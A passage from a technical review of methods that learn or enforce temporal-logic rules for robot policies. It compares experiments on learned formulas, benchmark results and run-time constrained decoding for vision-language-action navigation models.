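The second reason has better evidence. For one example formula per task, the researchers checked 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned formula against the true one. The true formula was violated in 1.3% and 18.5% of these runs for the two navigation tasks, 0% for wiping and 11.2% for peg insertion. If the peg formula is typical, at least 59% of all peg runs must have violated the learned formula, because otherwise the overall violation rate couldn't reach 63.3%. The 59% is calculated from the published figures, and the paper doesn't report it directly. It suggests that most of the peg violations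 came from policies that didn't satisfy their own learned formula.

Even so, the violations don't simply reflect a lack of skill, since the policies earned high task reward and were generally good at inserting the peg. If the penalty was too weak to outweigh the reward, they were competently optimizing an objective that favored breaking the rule, like the IRL robot that crossed lava to reach a charger. Training policies with the true formula at the same angles would show how many violations the training method causes by itself.

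### A misplaced bracket

The learned formula for the first navigation task looks almost identical to the true one. In the formulas below, each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour:

- True: G(red > 0.2) ∧ ((blue > 0.25) U (green < 0.08))
- Learned: (G(red > 0.205) ∧ (blue > 0.267)) U (green < 0.081)

The thresholds differ slightly, but the position of the brackets matters more. In the learned formula, the rule about red is inside the first part of the until. This usually makes no difference if the robot starts away from green, because the first part must hold at the first step and "always" then extends the rule about red to the whole run. But if the robot starts at green, the second part of the until already holds, so the formula requires nothing more.

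The following run satisfies the learned formula and violates the true one. It isn't from the paper.

| Step | Distance to green | Distance to red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

At step 2, the robot is too close to red. The task reward depends only on the distance to the goal, so a skilled robot starting at green would take this route whenever it is quickest. That would be a clear case of misgeneralization, and demonstrations that start elsewhere could not reveal the error. The learned formula for the second navigation task has a similar gap, since a robot starting in a red region satisfies it without visiting green or blue.

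Cho and colleagues also applied a peg rule learned in simulation to a real Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm. After 4 hours of training on the hardware at each angle, the arm inserted a peg into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90° while keeping stable contact. The researchers describe these trials as qualitative and report no success or violation rates, so we know that the rule is usable on a real arm but not how reliably the arm follows it.

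### Reading rules from detours

People who take a longer route than necessary usually have a reason. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, use this to infer formulas without any bad examples. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, while satisfying an unknown formula. Their algorithm works as follows:

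1. It finds a short formula that all the demonstrations satisfy. If the boundaries of the regions are unknown, it chooses them so that, as far as possible, no small change to a demonstration would lower its cost without breaking the formula.
2. A planner looks for a cheaper trajectory that also satisfies the formula.
3. If there is one, the formula can't explain why the demonstrator paid more, so the algorithm rejects it and tries another.
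4. The search ends when the planner finds nothing sufficiently cheaper.

Suppose every cell in the yard has a penalty of 1. On the training map, the road is the shortest route, so "reach the goal" fully explains the demonstration. On the new map, a person who takes the 5-cell road passes up a 3-cell gravel route. The algorithm would then reject "reach the goal" and search for a formula that excludes gravel. Like Cho's method, it can infer a rule from a demonstration only where following the rule means passing up a route with a lower total penalty.

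People also take longer routes by mistake, so the designer sets a tolerance δ. The planner looks only for trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, the limit for the 5-cell drive is about 4.5, and the gravel route's cost is low enough to reveal the rule. With δ = 0.7, the limit is about 2.9, and the algorithm misses the rule because the gravel route costs too much. The researchers used δ = 0.7 for two human demonstrations with a simulated Kuka arm, which had to fill a cup, pick it up and deliver it without tilting it. The algorithm still found the intended formula, and the arm could then complete the task from new starting positions.

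The detour is harder to interpret when the cost is also unknown. A driver who dislikes gravel enough, with w above 2/3, would take the road on the new map even without a rule. The researchers learned the formula and the cost together for a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions without hitting a building. From four demonstrations, they recovered the formula and the relative weights of path length and angular acceleration. But none of the possible costs included a preference for particular places, so only a rule could explain a detour around one. In the tests, they changed the quadrotor's start and goal.

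### A second environment and a real kitchen table

*Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, a longer article by the same researchers, shows how a second environment can help. A simulated robot has to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal, while avoiding obstacles. On one floor plan, the most efficient route passes the coffee machine before the goal anyway, so from a demonstration there the algorithm learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal. On the other floor plan, the demonstrator had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. With both demonstrations, the algorithm recovered the full rule, and the robot could use it to plan a route on a new floor plan. The algorithm was given the location of everything on each plan.

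For the hardware test, a person gave one demonstration in virtual reality. The robot had to put a can of soup in a box and deliver it upright, then deliver a box of crackers. The algorithm rejected 13 formulas and returned the intended one after 5 minutes, ignoring nine propositions about irrelevant objects. A Kuka arm then carried out the task among rearranged furniture and objects. It located most of the objects with a camera, which was accurate enough for the task even though the software registered a mustard bottle as upside down.

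This is a substantial change of scene, but Chou and colleagues report only one run and no success rate. They also knew the cost and the meaning of every proposition, and their search space closely matched the answer. The true formula uses four copies of one special operator, one of another and four "ands". They gave the search exactly these, plus one "eventually" and one node for each proposition. The algorithm still had to work out which propositions belonged where, but someone who didn't know the task would have needed to search a much larger space. The article compares the method with another formula learner on a toy problem but doesn't test whether a robot using IRL would have failed in the rearranged scene.

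### When the formula is correct

A correct formula doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested five methods that each train a single policy to follow many LTL formulas. The policies received correct formulas and labels, and none of the methods had to learn a reward from demonstrations. In one environment, a simulated robot moves among coloured zones whose positions change between runs. The researchers compared how the policies performed, without further training, on formulas of the kind used in training and on longer ones they had never received.

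| Method | Familiar: success | Familiar: violation | Familiar: neither | Unseen: success | Unseen: violation | Unseen: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 9% | 6% | 63% | 11% | 26% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 6% | 2% | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 9% | 7% | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 1% | 1% | 96% | 1% | 3% |

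A run counts as "neither" if the robot ran out of time without breaking a rule. For every method, these runs account for more than half of the lost successes, which suggests slow or confused behaviour more than a wrong goal. The longer formulas had the same limit of 1,000 steps, but GenZ-LTL averaged only about 500 steps when it succeeded.

Violations are harder to classify. A robot may enter a forbidden zone because it steers badly or because its policy gives too little weight to the rule. Results from GenZ-LTL, a method from the same group, suggest that this weight matters. GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint, and it broke the rules in 4–5% of runs on endless tasks in the zones, such as repeatedly visiting two colours while avoiding the others. On the same tasks, DeepLTL broke them in 17–34% of runs and GCRL-LTL in 23–46%. Both of those methods handle safety with a threshold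 that is hard to set for every formula at once.

Success also fell and violations rose when the robot had legs instead of wheels, saw camera images instead of distance readings, or faced moving zones. *SpecRLBench* therefore tests skill much more thoroughly than the experiments with learned formulas, but it always gives the policy the right goal. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a newer method with higher and steadier returns on familiar tasks in two of the same environments. An average return doesn't show whether the remaining failures were violations or timeouts.

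### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments relevant to changed conditions, excluding large robot policies pretrained on demonstrations. The last column refers to the published measurements.

| Experiment | Formula | Change at test | Setting | Measure | Could it tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, grid | Given | Starting cell | Simulation | Chance of satisfying the formula | No |
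| Zhou and Li, grid and control tasks | Given | None | Simulation | Violations and task performance | Partly, but only in familiar conditions |
| Djeumou and colleagues, ground vehicle | Given | Starting position | Simulation | Routes and total reward | Partly, from the routes |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, grid | Constraints given | Constraints removed | Simulation | Loss in the expert's objective | Yes: other learned rewards lost almost nothing |
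| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, lava grid | Lava rule given, drying rule learned | Charger removed, for the IRL baseline | Simulation | Route | Yes, but the baseline lacked the lava rule |
| Memarian and colleagues, aircraft | Learned through queries | Map | Simulation | Success rate | No |
| Watanabe and colleagues, lava grid | Safety rules given, the rest learned | Map, or the robot's possible moves | Simulation | Correctness of plans | No incorrect plans to classify |
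| Cho and colleagues, four tasks | Learned | Layout, surface or hole angle | Simulation | Violations, their size and task reward | Partly |
| Cho and colleagues, peg insertion | Learned | Hole angle | Hardware | Recorded insertions | No |
| Chou and colleagues, coffee errand | Learned | Floor plan | Simulation | Learned formula and one planned route | Yes, from the formula, but without an IRL baseline |
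| Chou and colleagues, deliveries | Learned | Furniture and objects | Hardware | One run | No failure to classify |
| Guo and colleagues, coloured zones | Given | Formula | Simulation | Success, violation or neither | Partly |

Small simulated worlds give the clearest answers because a program can compute a nearly perfect plan in them, so any remaining error must come from the goal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The learners had the same demonstrations but differed in whether they knew the constraints, which is the information being tested, and the map stayed the same. In their hardware trials, neither Cho's nor Chou's team ran a baseline on the changed task, so the trials can't show that the formula prevented a mistake that a robot with a learned reward would have made.

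## Can specifications steer large robot policies trained on demonstrations?

The largest robot policies learn from demonstrations without inferring a reward. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" and outputs the next action or a probability for each possible action. Its developers train it to reproduce the actions in a large collection of recorded demonstrations, and some then add reinforcement learning.

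The ambiguity remains, but it now concerns the policy. With IRL, a designer could compare candidate rewards or restrict the features. Here there is only a policy and no explicit reward, so a designer can apply a formula to the model's output actions or use the formula in further training.

### Removing actions that leave no way to comply

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, leave the model's parameters alone and change its action probabilities while the robot is moving. The requirement is an STL formula with a time limit. At every step, their method does the following:

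1. The model gives a probability to each action in a small fixed set, such as moving 0.2 metres forward or turning by 30°.
2. For each action, software simulates what would happen if the robot took it and then followed a backup policy, which engineers have trained only to satisfy the formula.
3. The software joins this simulated future to the robot's actual past and checks the whole trajectory against the formula.
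4. If the trajectory violates the formula, the action's probability becomes zero. The software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The robot draws its next action from the new probabilities.

Simulating up to the time limit matters when a task has a deadline. If a robot has to reach a charger within 60 steps, no step breaks the rule until time runs out, but at some point turning away from the charger guarantees that it will arrive late.

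The distribution in step 4 differs least from the model's own among all distributions that use only permitted actions, by a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 70% to driving onto the gravel, 20% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If only the turns are permitted, they get 67% and 33%, which keeps the model's two-to-one preference for left. The divergence is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the model had given the gravel only 1%, the divergence would have been about 0.01. Yüksel and Aksaray don't report how large the divergence was in their tests.

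The method needs a deterministic model of how each action moves the robot, and a map showing the walls, the large furniture and every region named in the formula. The locations of small objects can be unknown. If the movement model is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start, the robot is guaranteed to satisfy it, because the backup policy's next action always remains permitted. If the model is wrong, the robot may end up with no permitted action, in which case it follows the backup policy without a guarantee of satisfying the formula.

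Changing the model's actions as little as possible at each step doesn't minimize the change to the whole run. Suppose the model turns left or right at a gate with equal probability, and would then drive onto gravel nine times in ten after turning left but never after turning right. The backup policy can avoid the gravel after either turn, so the step-by-step approach leaves the two turns equally likely. But if we kept only the unmodified model's gravel-free runs, about 9% of them would turn left. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this approach of keeping only safe runs. In its simplest form, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the unmodified model would then complete the task safely. Calculating that chance exactly is impractical while the robot is moving, so they use an approximation.

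### A laptop, three regions and two forbidden areas

Yüksel and Aksaray tested three existing navigation models in a simulated home. SPOC learned only by imitating shortest routes, and FLaRe is SPOC with additional reinforcement learning. According to Yüksel and Aksaray, PoliFormer learned by reinforcement learning from scratch, so it is less relevant to learning from demonstrations.

In one example, FLaRe had to find an alarm clock, and there was one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. Without a formula, it went to the bedroom. With a formula that forbade the bedroom and required ten steps at a charging station, it docked first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

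In the main test, the instruction was "find a laptop". The formula required the robot to visit three regions in any order within 180 steps while avoiding two forbidden areas. The table gives results for 200 runs of each combination, with two ways of training the backup policy.

| Method | SPOC: formula / laptop | PoliFormer: formula / laptop | FLaRe: formula / laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% / 81.5% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
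| First backup policy (funnel) | 100% / 71.5% | 100% / 97.5% | 100% / 99% |
| Second backup policy (TGPO) | 100% / 59% | 100% / 85% | 100% / 95.5% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because nobody had told the unmodified models to visit the three regions. A better baseline would let the backup policy visit the regions first and then hand over to the model. That should also satisfy the formula, and it would leave at least 320 of the 500 allowed steps for finding the laptop. Without this comparison, it is unclear what the step-by-step mixing adds.

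Task success fell by 10 or 22.5 points for SPOC and by at most 4.5 for FLaRe. Yüksel and Aksaray note that policies trained by imitation tend to struggle in situations outside their demonstrations, and following the formula puts the robot in such situations. They suggest that task success fell more with the second backup policy because it was more cautious, so fewer actions counted as permitted.

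The 100% figure also applies only to the formula's time window. After step 180, the unmodified model controls the robot, which may enter a forbidden area without violating the formula.

### Looking one step ahead

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) had already applied constrained decoding to robots. Language-model developers use this technique to force output into a valid format by blocking every next word or symbol that would break it. For a robot, the software has to predict where each action would lead before it can check the action against the formula. The hard version assigns zero probability to any action whose predicted next position would violate the formula.

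Their method looks only one step ahead, so it suits rules that a single wrong step can break. They tested rules such as "avoid these regions", "don't enter region 2 before region 1" and "once you leave, don't come back". The second rule is a weak until, because it explicitly allows the robot never to reach region 1. A robot that starts in a permitted place can satisfy all of these rules by standing still.

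A soft version makes unsafe actions less likely but still possible. It computes the robustness r of the trajectory with each candidate action added, and adds β exp(αr) to the action's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. With α = 1 and β = 10, this multiplies the probability of an action with robustness 0.3 by about 85 relative to one with robustness −0.1. But for an "always" requirement, robustness is the worst margin so far. By the published definition, once a robot has gone 5 centimetres into a forbidden region, a later step 3 centimetres into one gets the same robustness as a step that stays out.

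The experiments used the same three models in hundreds of simulated homes, with randomly placed regions. The filtering baseline had the same formula but replaced a forbidden action with a default one, such as turning on the spot. Here are the results for avoiding regions:

| Method | SPOC: rule / task | PoliFormer: rule / task | FLaRe: rule / task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 72% / 82.5% | 77% / 82.5% | 75.5% / 82% |
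| Filtering | 100% / 72% | 100% / 75.5% | 100% / 78.5% |
| Hard version | 100% / 72.5% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 81% |
| Soft version | 93% / 76% | 87.5% / 83.5% | 83% / 82.5% |

The hard version also reached 100% on the ordering and no-return rules. Across the three rules, it beat filtering on task success in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 points. With 200 runs each, any one difference could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests a small benefit from keeping the model's weighting of the safe actions.

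Kapoor and colleagues also tested SafeVLA, a policy trained with explicit penalties for unsafe behaviour. Adding the hard version reduced its safety cost from 0.205 to 0.015 and its task success from 86.5% to 82%. With FLaRe, the cost fell only from 0.192 to 0.115. The hard version blocks every violation it predicts, so the remaining cost presumably came from wrong predictions or events the formulas didn't cover.

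A low safety cost can also mean that the robot stopped before completing its task. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a selected episode in which a robot had to find an apple. The unmodified policy failed with a safety cost of 23. The soft version of constrained decoding ended the episode early, without reaching the apple, with a cost of 3. Their method reached the apple with a cost of 11. Across six settings, their method reduced average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5% and kept task success within 2.5 points of the unmodified policy.

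### Putting the formula into training

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, trained a model to take a formula as input along with the images and the instruction. They started with 3,000 recorded flights of a simulated quadcopter in ten warehouses. Software then generated formulas about the quadcopter's position over time and checked which flights satisfied them, since none had been flown with a formula in mind.

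The model first trained to imitate flights that satisfied the formula it received. It then trained on pairs of flights with the same task and warehouse and similar starting positions, where one flight satisfied the formula and the other violated it. This second stage favoured the flight that satisfied the formula and added an extra penalty if the model became worse at reproducing it.

The researchers tested the model on formulas from training, on familiar formulas with new thresholds and times, and on formulas with new structures. Each cell gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, then the share that completed the task.

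| Method | Training formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without formulas | 41.3% / 90.5% | 50.0% / 93.9% | 56.8% / 89.3% |
| First stage only | 61.7% / 87.2% | 59.5% / 91.2% | 64.5% / 85.2% |
| First-stage training plus a reward for robustness | 76.2% / 68.5% | 71.1% / 75.9% | 77.5% / 68.6% |
| Both stages | 82.0% / 89.0% | 74.8% / 92.2% | 82.0% / 87.5% |

Rewarding robustness directly made the drone seek larger margins than the formulas required, which made it worse at its task. Doubling the weight of that reward reduced task success on the training formulas to 45%. Using the paired flights avoided most of this loss.

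The full method still violated a quarter of the formulas with new numbers. If 92.2% of runs completed the task and 25.2% violated the formula, then in at least 17.4% the drone reached its targets but broke the rule on the way, so lack of skill can't explain all of the violations. The published rates don't show whether the drone missed a threshold by a few centimetres or the formula had no effect. The tests also used new formulas but no new warehouses, and Wang and colleagues assume that the formula and the instruction never conflict.

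*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language instruction with a formula. On 128 new formulas for a simulated robot arm, its model succeeded on the first attempt 18.75% of the time, compared with 4.17% for a model given ordinary language. When the models had 256 attempts at each task and needed only one success, the rates were 59.6% and 37.0%. A robot could use the extra attempts only if it could first check them in a reliable simulator.

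### How common are such tests?

Manganaris and colleagues call the use of logical specifications in learning from recorded data "the most recent and shallowest development" in their survey. Researchers have tested most combinations of specifications with IRL only in very simple discrete worlds or standard control problems. They have tested methods that add a formula to imitation on harder tasks, including multi-stage manipulation and navigation with a real four-legged robot. The main results above for large policies all come from simulation.

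According to the survey, researchers turn to run-time methods because many tools that prove properties of neural networks in advance handle only fairly small networks of a simple type, while state-of-the-art robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. Policies that take a formula as input, such as Wang's, are more flexible but aren't guaranteed to satisfy the formula.

Manganaris and colleagues also point out that most algorithms for learning from LTL assume that the formula describes the whole task. They ask for more work on combining formulas with another objective, since a robot that only has to keep returning to its charger can satisfy the formula by staying there. The large policies above have a second objective, the instruction, but no formula checks whether the robot follows it.

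### Obeying a rule without having the right goal

FLaRe had the same parameters when it avoided the bedroom as when it went straight there. The experiment therefore shows that the run-time method works, but provides no evidence about what FLaRe had learned to pursue. A formula about rooms also doesn't limit what the robot does inside the permitted ones, so it could still knock over a vase there.

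The experiments above measure rule violations and task success, but none puts two possible goals in conflict, as the mazes with moved cheese did. If a policy had learned to go to kitchens instead of finding mugs, a formula that keeps the robot out of the bathroom would not change that goal, and the robot would still satisfy the formula in every run.

Run-time methods could still give a useful warning if engineers recorded how much probability the formula removes at each step. A policy that regularly assigns 70% probability to driving onto gravel depends on the formula to stay off it, even if its violation rate is zero. A low figure would be less informative, because it could also mean that the robot had not yet been anywhere that gravel was the shorter route.
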